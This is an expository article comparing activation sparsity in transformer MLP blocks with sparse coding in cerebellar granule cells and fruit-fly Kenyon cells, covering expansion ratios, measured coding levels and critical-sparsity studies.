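# Activation sparsity in transformer MLP layers compared with cerebellar granule cells and insect Kenyon cells

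## The wide hidden layer in transformers, the cerebellum and the mushroom body

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. The MLP block maps the token's vector onto a wider layer of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and maps the result back to the original size. In a trained model, only a small share of those units matters for any one token, which is usually called activation sparsity.

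Two circuits in animal brains have much the same outline as a transformer's MLP layer. One is the cerebellum, a part of the vertebrate brain best known for helping to control movement. The other is the mushroom body, the centre of associative memory in insects. In both, a modest number of input fibres connects to a far larger population of small neurons (granule cells in the cerebellum, Kenyon cells in the mushroom body), which in turn connects to a few output neurons through synapses that change with learning. Neuroscientists have had mathematical theories of such layers since David Marr published one in 1969. It is far from certain that those theories carry over to transformers, but if they did, they would explain what the wide layer is for, and perhaps how a language model fits so many concepts into so few dimensions.

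### The MLP block, plain and gated

For each token, a running vector called the residual stream passes through the whole transformer, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the plain MLP block as a function of that vector $x$. If the matrix $K$ has one row $k_i$ for each unit of the wide layer, and $V$ has one column $v_i$ for each, then (leaving out constant offsets)

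$$f(x) = V\,\sigma(Kx) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i .$$

The units of the wide layer are the hidden neurons. Hidden neuron $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with its input weights $k_i$, applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, and scales its output vector $v_i$ by the result. The block's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. Li and colleagues use ReLU for $\sigma$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a hidden neuron with a negative dot product adds nothing to the sum. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, two of which have positive dot products. For that input, deleting the half of each matrix that belongs to the other two neurons would not change the output.

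In T5-Base, a fairly small Google language model, $x$ has 768 entries and the wide layer has 3,072 hidden neurons. Each MLP block therefore has about 4.7 million weights, and the model has 24 of these blocks. The expansion ratio, the number of units in the wide layer divided by the number of input channels, is four. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) calls four the canonical value for transformers.

Most current models have moved on from the plain block, though. They use a gated one, and *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most common kind:

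$$f(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\,(W_{\text{up}}\,x) \odot \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\,\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. Each hidden neuron now computes two dot products with $x$, one using the gate matrix and one using the up matrix. It applies SiLU to the first, called the gate value, and multiplies the result by the second to get its activation. For strongly negative gate values, SiLU comes very close to zero without reaching it. A gated block therefore has almost no hidden neurons at exactly zero, and counting the inactive ones requires choosing a threshold.

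Because gating adds a third matrix, designers who switch to it tend to narrow the wide layer. A gated block with a ratio of 8/3 has as many weights as a plain block with a ratio of four. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, is a dense model, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token. Its residual stream has 6,656 dimensions and its wide layer has 19,968 hidden neurons, a ratio of exactly three. Across 52 layers, the three matrices contain about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion weights in the transformer layers.

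A mixture-of-experts layer has two expansion ratios, a total ratio that counts all its hidden neurons and an active ratio that counts only those used for a given token. Such a model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model of that series, V4-Pro, has a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions. Each layer has 384 routed experts plus one that every token uses, each with 3,072 hidden neurons. That makes 1,182,720 hidden neurons per layer and a total expansion ratio of 165. But each token uses only six routed experts and the shared one, which together have 21,504 hidden neurons, so the active ratio is three, the same as in Muse Glimmer. The router therefore excludes 98% of the layer's hidden neurons for each token before the layer computes any hidden activations.

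The expansion ratio can also depend on which vector is counted as the input. In Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the experts work on a compressed copy of the residual stream, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. The total ratio for its 896 routed experts is 768 if the compressed copy is the input, or 384 if the full residual stream is. The same ambiguity arises in the cerebellum.

### From mossy fibres to Purkinje cells

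By an often-cited count, the cerebellum contains more than half of all neurons in the mammalian nervous system, and *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* attributes this entirely to the granule cells. They receive input from mossy fibres, which are axons from the brainstem and spinal cord that carry sensory and motor signals. A granule cell has a few short dendrites, each ending in a claw that wraps around a swelling of a mossy fibre called a rosette. The cell's axon rises towards the surface and splits in two to form a parallel fibre (more than 3 mm long in rats), which passes a long row of Purkinje cells, the only output of the cerebellar cortex. The fibre keeps a stable connection with about half of the Purkinje cells it crosses, according to *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*.

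Estimates of the expansion in the cerebellum differ. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, use a count from the cat of about 200,000 granule cells and 7,000 mossy fibres upstream of a single Purkinje cell, a ratio of about 29. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, counted cells and rosettes under the microscope in rats and found only 2.9 granule cells per rosette.

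The two figures are compatible, because one mossy fibre forms many rosettes that all pass on the same signal. *Disynaptic cerebrocerebellar pathways originating from multiple functionally distinct cortical areas* reports around 50 rosettes for each neuron that sends out a mossy fibre, and cites an earlier figure of 46 for rats. Multiplying the two rat numbers gives about 130 granule cells per input neuron over the whole cerebellum, though this is a rough estimate because the measurements come from different regions. The cat's 29 is probably the fairest figure to compare with an MLP block, because it is based on the number of distinct input lines and the number of units available to one output, which are 768 and 3,072 in T5-Base.

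The number of inputs per granule cell is much less disputed. Billings and colleagues give an average of about four, with a range from two to seven, and note that this number has been conserved since the first fish. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, traced 53 complete granule cells through electron microscope images of a mouse cerebellum and found an average of 4.00 inputs. Theories since Marr have usually assumed that each cell's inputs are a random sample of the mossy fibers within reach. Han and colleagues found that pairs of granule cells shared fewer inputs than chance would predict, whereas an earlier reconstruction that they cite found more sharing than chance. Random wiring looks like a decent first approximation, but it is unsettled whether granule cells share more or fewer inputs than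 it predicts.

### From projection neurons to output neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has the best-mapped mushroom body, and smell is its best-studied input. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024), each receptor neuron in the fly's nose usually carries one type of odour receptor, and all neurons with the same receptor converge on the same one of 51 small clusters called glomeruli. Projection neurons carry the signal from the glomeruli to the Kenyon cells, and most of the relevant ones each take input from only one glomerulus.

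The number of Kenyon cells varies between flies. Textbooks give about 2,000, while *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, which uses complete wiring diagrams, reports 2,597 and 2,580 for the two hemispheres of one fly and 1,917 for one hemisphere of another. About 130 projection neurons of 58 types carry smell signals to the Kenyon cells. The expansion ratio is therefore between 15 and 20 counting projection neurons, or between 33 and 45 counting their types, which treats neurons of one type as carrying nearly the same signal. Both ranges are slight overestimates because some Kenyon cells get little of their input from smell. Each Kenyon cell receives about seven inputs, which are chosen largely at random, so the wiring differs from one fly to the next.

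*Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports that only 34 output neurons, of 21 types, read out the Kenyon cells in each hemisphere. They meet the Kenyon cells' axons in 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons that signal reward or punishment. When an odour arrives with a reward, the dopamine weakens the synapses from the Kenyon cells active at that moment onto output neurons that drive avoidance. The fly then approaches the odour because the drive to avoid it is weaker. In the cerebellum, the teaching signal comes through a separate set of axons, the climbing fibres, which reach the Purkinje cells and adjust the synapses that parallel fibres make there.

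Theorists long assumed that all the learning happened at these output synapses and that the wide layer's input synapses stayed fixed after development. Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues (2025) collect the evidence against this in *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures*. Synapses from mossy fibres onto granule cells grow stronger or weaker with use, both in brain slices and in anaesthetised rodents, and a recent experiment found similar changes between projection neurons and some Kenyon cells. It is still unclear how much these changes contribute to what the animal learns, and the output synapses remain the better-established site of learning.

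### Some vocabulary

Neuroscientists call the granule cells and the Kenyon cells expansion layers, meaning layers that have more units than their input has channels and are followed by a readout. The wide layer of an MLP block also fits this definition. The coding level of an expansion layer is the fraction of its units that are active for one input (Xie and colleagues average this over inputs), and a code is sparse when its coding level is low. Activation sparsity is the fraction of hidden neurons that are zero for a token, or that one could set to zero with little loss in performance. A ReLU block with a coding level of 3%, roughly that of T5-Base, has an activation sparsity of 97%.

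A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the text being in French. Features need not correspond one to one with neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works best when features are rare, but a feature that appears only once in a million tokens may still involve hundreds of hidden neurons when it appears.

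### Where the comparison came from

Zhang and colleagues seem to have been the first to compare sparse activation in transformers with activity in the brain. Their October 2021 paper showed that most inputs activate only a tiny share of the hidden neurons in a T5 model, and the revised version of April 2022 likened this to sparse activity in the human brain. Li and colleagues then made the comparison more prominent. They pointed out that earlier artificial networks were sparse because researchers added a penalty during training, while transformers become sparse without one. Both papers base the comparison on brains in general rather than on a particular circuit.

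In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) connect MLPs to the cerebellum through a memory model that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988, which closely resembles the cerebellum's wiring. The equation for reading from this memory is almost the same as the one for a plain MLP block, a similarity they credit Kanerva with noting in 1993. They still had to change an ordinary MLP considerably to bring it close to the biological circuit. They kept only the few most active units for each input, forbade negative weights, removed the constant offsets and normalised both inputs and weights. The SwiGLU block has no offsets either, but standard language models allow negative weights and don't limit how many hidden neurons may be active.

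The best argument that a shared shape implies a shared function is convergent evolution. Rudelt and colleagues stress that distantly related animals have arrived at this circuit, and that it serves rapid associative learning, often from a single trial. A design that keeps reappearing is presumably useful. But engineers, not evolution, chose the width of the transformer's hidden layer, and training sets its weights over trillions of tokens, after which they normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

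A mathematical result weakens the inference further. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020) treats mossy fibres, granule cells and Purkinje cells as a three-layer network. Funahashi and Cybenko proved in 1989 that such a network can approximate any smooth function, given enough units in the middle layer and the right weights, and the paper gives this as a reason for having so many granule cells. But because networks with this structure can compute so many different functions, the shared structure is little evidence that transformers and these brain circuits compute the same one. Evidence for a shared function has to come from more specific facts, such as how many units are active, what keeps the others inactive and what the learned weights store.

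The transformer and the brain circuits share a general outline, but their wiring differs. A hidden neuron in T5-Base has a weight for each of its 768 input channels, while a granule cell samples only four out of thousands. The transformer's output is as wide as its input because it has to go back into the residual stream for the next layer, while the brain circuits narrow to far fewer output cells.

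| Circuit | Input channels | Units in the wide layer | Inputs per unit | Readout size | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, one MLP block | 768 | 3,072 | 768 | 768 | Input and output weights, in training |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, one MLP block | 6,656 | 19,968 | 6,656, through two matrices | 6,656 | Input and output weights, in training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one layer of experts | 7,168 | 1,182,720 in total, 21,504 per token | 7,168, through two matrices | 7,168 | Input and output weights, in training |
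| Cerebellum, behind one Purkinje cell (cat) | about 7,000 mossy fibres | about 200,000 granule cells | about 4 | 1 Purkinje cell | Mainly output synapses; input synapses also change |
| Mushroom body, one hemisphere (fruit fly) | about 130 projection neurons | 1,917 to 2,597 Kenyon cells | about 7 | 34 output neurons | Mainly output synapses; some input synapses also change |

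## How many hidden neurons a trained transformer uses per token

When a model's nonlinearity produces exact zeros, researchers measure activation sparsity by counting them. In one well-known model of this kind, about 3% of hidden neurons are active for a given token. Most current models use nonlinearities that don't produce exact zeros, so researchers set the weakest activations to zero and check how much worse the model gets. The usual estimate for these models is that between a fifth and a half of the hidden neurons matter for a given token.

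### Counting exact zeros

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base to fill in missing stretches of web text and measured how many of its ReLU neurons were active (above zero) throughout training. At the start, about 50% were active for any one token, because random weights give a positive dot product about as often as a negative one. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The densest layer averaged 12.0% (about 370 neurons) and the sparsest 1.1% (about 34). The percentages were nearly the same on text outside the training data.

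The set of active neurons changes from token to token. The average would be equally low if the same 83 neurons were active for every token and the other 2,989 never were, but the layer would then in effect be just 83 neurons wide. To check, Li and colleagues ran 800 passages of 512 tokens through a trained T5-Base and recorded how often each neuron in the first layer was active. Every neuron was active at least once. The least active neuron was active for about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four out of 409,600. A few were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active for less than a tenth of the tokens. The other layers looked similar.

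The model still has to compute all 3,072 dot products to determine which neurons are active, so sparsity saves computation mainly in the MLP's second layer.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5 that differed only in the width of their hidden layers. In the wider versions, a smaller percentage of neurons was active for each token, but the number of active neurons was higher, so wider models were sparser only when measured by percentage. The same pattern appears in much larger models. Deeper versions of T5 were sparser too, and in a 32-layer model many of the middle layers had under 1% of their neurons active.

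Activations are also sparse in image models. The standard Vision Transformer uses GELU, a smooth function that rarely gives an exact zero, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so they could count exact zeros. Accuracy on a large image classification task barely changed (from 47.78% to 47.58%), and about 6% of the hidden neurons were active per input.

Few language models still use plain ReLU, but some recent ones use its square. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted the zeros in two of these models, aiming to save training memory by storing only the nonzero values. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, whose layers include 24 MLP blocks, each with 4,096 inputs and 21,504 hidden neurons. Over about a million tokens of web text, 92.7% of the hidden neurons were zero on average, leaving about 1,560 active in each block. This may slightly overcount the zeros, because the square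 of a very small number can round to zero in the 16-bit format.

The other was Modded-NanoGPT, a small model with 162 million parameters. Its share of zeros started at about 50%, as in T5-Base, but rose only to about 82% during training. Both models have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, yet Modded-NanoGPT's coding level is more than six times as high. The models differ in their data, training objective, nonlinearity and length of training, so the comparison can't show what causes the gap. Still, not every model with a ReLU-like function ends up at T5-Base's 3%.

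The pattern of sparsity across layers also differs between models. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, the first few and last few layers tended to be the densest. Of the seven Nemotron-H layers that Zhu and colleagues list, the earliest is the sparsest, with 97.2% zeros, and the densest, with 86.5% zeros, is near the middle of the model.

These figures are averages over many tokens, which can hide a lot of variation between tokens. In Nemotron-H, the densest of 256 text sequences still had 91.8% zeros, but each sequence contains 4,096 tokens, so a handful of very dense tokens would barely change its average. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) compared single tokens in their own models and found that the densest token often had orders of magnitude more active neurons than the average one.

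Those models had gated blocks, but with ReLU in place of SiLU. A negative gate value then becomes zero, and so does its product with the up value, which means that the hidden neuron is exactly off. What removes the exact zeros from most current models is therefore the smooth SiLU function, and not the gating. (With a mild penalty on large activations during training, over 99% of the hidden neurons in these gated models were zero.)

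### Deleting activations until accuracy drops

For the many models that do use SiLU or GELU, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations one can delete before the model gets noticeably worse. They call this functional sparsity. For each token, they keep the largest activations, ignoring sign, until these add up to at least a chosen fraction $p$ of the layer's total, and they set the rest to zero. In symbols, this "top-p" rule for a vector $v$ of $n$ activations is

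$$\text{top-p}(v) = m_p \odot v, \qquad m_p = \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} \|m\|_0 \;\;\text{such that}\;\; \|m \odot v\|_1 \ge p\,\|v\|_1 .$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones (keep) and zeros (delete), $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in it, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$. The resulting sparsity is the fraction of zeros in $m_p$.

Suppose a layer has five activations: 6, −0.5, 2, 0.2 and −1.3. Their absolute values add up to 10. With $p = 0.9$, the rule must keep a total of at least 9. The 6 and the 2 add up to only 8, so it also keeps the −1.3 and deletes the other two, for a sparsity of 40%. With $p = 0.8$, the 6 and the 2 are enough, and the sparsity is 60%. If the 6 were a 600, it would make up over 99% of the total, and the rule would delete the other four at either setting. Something like this probably happens in real models. Szatkowski and colleagues saw unusually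 high sparsity in the gate values of a few layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they attribute to a few enormous outliers.

Keeping a fixed number of activations gave almost the same results as top-p, while keeping every activation above a set fraction of the largest did worse in some cases. The choice of rule seems to matter much less than how much damage is allowed.

To get one number per model, they applied the rule to every layer at once, with the same $p$, and ran the model on nine standard tests that include science questions, trivia and reading comprehension. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. A model that originally answered 70% of the questions correctly, for example, must still answer at least 69.3% correctly. The table gives critical sparsity for the hidden neurons of several base models (models without later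 training as assistants). The last two columns are calculated from the others by multiplication, so they are approximate.

| Model | Layers | Hidden neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per layer | Neurons kept per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,440 | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,240 | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,690 | 225,000 |
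| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,570 | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44.4% | 4,550 | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 51.9% | 6,900 | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 46.5% | 2,600 | 62,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 3,170 | 114,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 9,490 | 608,000 |

In Gemma 3, critical sparsity rises steadily with model size. It rises less in Llama, and in Qwen2.5 it rises and falls, perhaps because the larger Qwen models don't grow evenly in width and depth. The larger models also work at a lower $p$, so the neurons that one can delete account for more of the total activation as well as more of the layer.

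The number of neurons kept also rises with model size, as it did in the wider versions of T5, but in Gemma most of the increase comes from more layers. Each layer of the 27B model is about three times as wide as a layer of the 1B model but keeps only about 60% more neurons.

A good part of the sparsity this method detects isn't specific to the hidden layer, because the small entries of almost any vector add little to its total. If activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 35% of them would hold only 10% of the total magnitude. Szatkowski and colleagues also applied their rule to the vector that enters the MLP block, before any nonlinearity has pushed its entries towards zero, and could delete 29% of its entries in Gemma 3 1B and 51% in Gemma 3 27B. The hidden layer's critical sparsity is clearly higher, at 50% and 74%.

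Some of the difference probably comes from the multiplication in a gated block. In the 27B model, 53% of the gate values or 42% of the up values can be deleted, but 74% of their products can be. Multiplying tends to widen the relative differences between neurons. For example, if one neuron has a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3, and another has 0.5 and 0.4, the first neuron's gate value is 4 times as large and its up value is 7.5 times as large, but its activation is 30 times as large.

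The result also depends on the model's later training and on the test. Gemma 3 27B has a critical sparsity of 74% as a base model and 84% after instruction tuning, which turns it into an assistant without changing its architecture. LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked text over several passes, has a critical sparsity of 51% on WinoGrande and 83% on PIQA, both tests of common sense. The 99% threshold is also a choice, suited to engineers who want to make models cheaper to run. A SiLU model would have almost no sparsity if its output had to stay exactly the same. Szatkowski and colleagues, however, describe their figures as a lower bound, since adjusting the rule for each layer might allow more deletions for the same loss of accuracy.

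These figures depend heavily on the method, but the method can't explain why Gemma looks so much denser than T5-Base. Deleting an activation that is already zero changes nothing, so a ReLU model's critical sparsity is at least as high as its percentage of zeros. Critical sparsity is therefore at least 93% for Nemotron-H-8B, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, a gated SiLU model with about as many parameters. Nemotron-H has about 37,500 active hidden neurons per token across all its MLP blocks, compared with about 221,000 for Llama at its critical sparsity. The nonlinearity may not be the whole reason, because the two models differ in other ways, including that Nemotron-H has fewer MLP blocks. However, the very low coding levels all come from models with ReLU or its square, and the comparison with the brain started with models of this kind.

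Szatkowski and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions that a layer uses over a whole batch of tokens. They put the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per token and one column per neuron and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives fractions $q_k$, and then

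$$\text{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Relative to the width of the layer, effective rank fell as models got larger, in both Gemma and Llama. Szatkowski and colleagues take this as a sign of growing redundancy, which would mean that more activations could be deleted. It is weaker evidence than critical sparsity, though, because a layer can be very sparse and still have a high effective rank. If every token activated just one neuron, and a different one each time, the layer would be as sparse as possible, but its effective rank could also be as high as possible. In their data, gate values had about the same effective rank as hidden activations, although one can delete far fewer gate values. Effective rank also can't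 exceed the number of tokens in the batch, so if a batch has fewer tokens than the layer has neurons, the relative figure will tend to fall as layers get wider, regardless of how redundant the activations are.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Two studies from November 2026 measured the damage by loss instead of test accuracy. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so it reflects changes in confidence even when the model's answers stay the same.

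Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 (using natural logarithms), this increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on a typical prediction.

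Tigges and colleagues also looked at individual neurons and found that a neuron had most of its influence on the rest of the network when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These extremes make up about 6% of its activations, which is consistent with the 7.8% of neurons they kept per token. The two figures should be close because the average share of neurons that matter for a token must equal the average share of tokens for which a neuron matters. They use these results to argue that single neurons are good units for interpreting a model.

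The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6, a gated SiLU model, is in the same range as Nemotron-H's, but it excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and whose neurons Tigges and colleagues all left on. The second study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counts the shared expert in the same ablation and finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons, which raises the count from 320 of 4,096 to roughly 820 of 4,600. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak neurons in the shared expert could also be removed, the model had to keep 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise. The 12% figure is probably the best one to compare with a dense model's, because every neuron was ranked the same way.

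The same study then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many hidden neurons as the smallest, so it had to keep about 20 times as many per token.

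| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The families differ a lot in the last column, partly because they cover different ranges of size. Two Granite mixture-of-experts models also showed a rise, mostly because the larger model has more layers.

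For Gemma 3 27B, the 21.5% from the loss criterion is fairly close to the 26% that remains at critical sparsity, which is reassuring given how different the two criteria are. They agree less well on small models. Critical sparsity leaves half of the hidden neurons in Gemma 3 1B, whereas by the loss criterion even the 270M model needs only 38%. By both criteria, larger models have a lower coding level but more neurons that matter for each token.

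### How routing changes the percentages

The choice of which neurons to count matters even more in a mixture-of-experts model. Szatkowski and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to eight of the 128 experts in a layer. Inside the chosen experts, critical sparsity was at least as high as in dense models, and some individual experts were much sparser than the average. If a token needed 40% of the neurons in its eight experts, for example, that would be only 2.5% of all the neurons in the layer, because the router has already excluded 94% of them.

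Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators. The 2.5% is the share of all the model's hidden neurons that are active for one token, while the 40% is the share active within the experts that receive the token. Only the 40% is comparable with the figures for dense models. Designers can lower the 2.5% just by adding experts, even if nothing changes inside any of them.

Routing also affects how specific single neurons look. In mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. To see how much of this was due to the router, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as specific. In those two models, much of the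 specificity therefore comes from grouping similar tokens beforehand. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the test on that model.

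## How many granule and Kenyon cells are active at once

A typical odour reliably activates about 5–10% of a fruit fly's Kenyon cells, not far from the percentages in the sparsest language models. Researchers have not agreed on a figure for granule cells. Theorists expected very few to be active at once, but recordings from behaving animals have often shown large groups active together. Comparing only percentages can be misleading, because a fly has roughly 20 to 40 times as many active Kenyon cells per input channel as T5-Base has active hidden neurons per input dimension.

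### Few cells per odour, or few odours per cell

Neuroscientists distinguish population sparseness, which is high when each input activates few cells, from lifetime sparseness, which is high when each cell responds to few inputs. The coding level measures population sparseness.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 cells with 50 odours and records the results in a grid, with a row for each cell, a column for each odour, and a tick wherever a cell responded. The share of ticks in a column is the fraction of cells that responded to that odour, and the share in a row is the fraction of odours that cell responded to. As with neurons and tokens, the two shares must have the same average, but their spread around it can differ greatly. If the same six cells responded to every odour and the other 94 to none, every column would have 6% ticks, but the set of active cells would give downstream neurons no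 information about which odour was present.

### Recordings from Kenyon cells

In *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* (2008), Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent measured both kinds of sparseness. They used whole-cell recording, which measures a single cell's voltage through a fine glass pipette and so picks up every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends down its axon). They recorded from 71 Kenyon cells and tested each with about ten odours from a panel of 25, giving six half-second puffs of each odour. They counted a cell as responding to an odour if its firing rate rose more than 3.5 standard deviations above baseline within two seconds of odour onset, on at least half of the puffs.

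On average, an odour activated 6% of the Kenyon cells, and a cell responded to 6% of the odours it was tested with. The corresponding figures for projection neurons were 59% and 53%. Among Kenyon cells, the standard deviation was 5 percentage points across odours but 12 points across cells. Some of the spread across cells is due to small samples, since with ten odours per cell it would be about 7.5 points even if all cells were equally likely to respond. The rest probably reflects real differences between cells, which partly follow cell type. Cells whose axons run to the α′/β′ lobes of the mushroom body responded to more odours than the others, while only one of the 15 γ cells responded to any.

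Recording from one cell at a time is slow and can't show a whole pattern of activity. In *Cellular-Resolution Population Imaging Reveals Robust Sparse Coding in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, Honegger, Campbell and Turner (2011) instead watched more than 100 Kenyon cells at once under a microscope. They used flies whose Kenyon cells make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell spikes. In 933 cells from eight flies, a single-chemical odour activated about 5% of cells on average. No odour averaged more than 10%, although the figure in individual flies went up to 17%. Most cells responded to none of the odours, as expected when each fly is tested with only a handful.

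The coding level was also fairly steady across kinds of odour. Two chemicals that each activated about 9% of the cells activated only 11% when blended. The smells of orange, mango, vinegar and yeast, which are complex mixtures, activated about as many cells as single chemicals. The average stayed below 20% over a tenfold range of concentrations, and the first puff of an experiment usually activated the most cells, whatever its concentration. The share of active neurons seems to vary more in language models, judging by the very dense tokens that Cetin and colleagues found.

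Both fly studies required a cell to respond on about half of the trials or more. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* (Srinivasan, Daste and colleagues, 2023) examined what this rule leaves out by reanalysing recordings of 124 Kenyon cells in one fly, which had smelled seven odours six times each. About 12% of the cells responded on a single trial. Reliable cells, which responded to that odour on more than half of its trials, made up 5 percentage points of this, and unreliable cells made up the other 7. Across all six trials of an odour, 29% of the cells responded at least once but were not reliable. The coding level of the same cells is therefore 5% if only reliable cells count, 12% if every cell that responds on a single trial counts, and 35% if every cell that responds at least once in six trials counts.

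Some of the unreliable responses may be measurement noise. When Honegger and colleagues puffed air from an empty vial at one fly, three of 121 cells passed their test for a response. At that rate, about 14% of cells would pass at least once in six trials with no odour. Noise could therefore account for up to half of the 29%, though this is a rough estimate from a single puff. Reliable cells also responded more strongly than unreliable ones, so they probably contribute disproportionately to the readout.

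The usual figure of 5–10% covers only the Kenyon cells that respond reliably to an odour. Parnas and colleagues give this figure in their review and add that about 20% respond unreliably. The reliable responses also seem to last. In *Protocol for a saline-free surgical preparation of adult Drosophila* (2026), about 60 Kenyon cells per fly were followed for a week, and most kept the same odour preferences.

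### Recordings from granule cells

Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 published similar theories, in which they predicted that granule cells would be sparsely active, each firing rarely because it responded to its own combination of mossy fibres. Testing this required recording from many granule cells at once in an awake animal, which became practical only with calcium imaging. According to *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, three laboratories working on mice and zebrafish then found large populations active at once, during sensory stimuli or in tasks such as licking and pressing a lever, although some evidence still favoured sparse coding.

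In *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) imaged 543 granule cells in six zebrafish larvae while the fish followed moving bars with their eyes. In 187 cells (34%), a simple model based on the bars' velocity explained at least half of the variation in the calcium signal.

However, this 34% is the share of cells whose activity followed one kind of stimulus over a whole session, not a coding level. Some of these cells became active only when the bars moved in one direction, some when the bars moved in either direction, and some became less active during movement. The share active at any one moment could therefore be lower than 34%, or higher if many of the remaining cells were active for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't measure lifetime sparseness, which would require many different stimuli.

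In mice, the number of granule cells active at once seems to depend heavily on what the animal is doing. *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice* (Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues, 2012) reports that activity rose in granule cells throughout the imaged area when mice ran on a floating ball. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* reports the first whole-cell recordings from these cells in awake mice, which showed that they fired very little at rest. The two findings are compatible if running activates many cells that are otherwise quiet.

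*Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (Hull, 2020) points out that most of the dense activity comes from complex behaviours, in which the cerebellum is probably representing many movements and sensations at once. A mouse running on a ball also sees the room move and feels the ball under its feet, so finding a third of its granule cells active would not show how many each input would activate alone.

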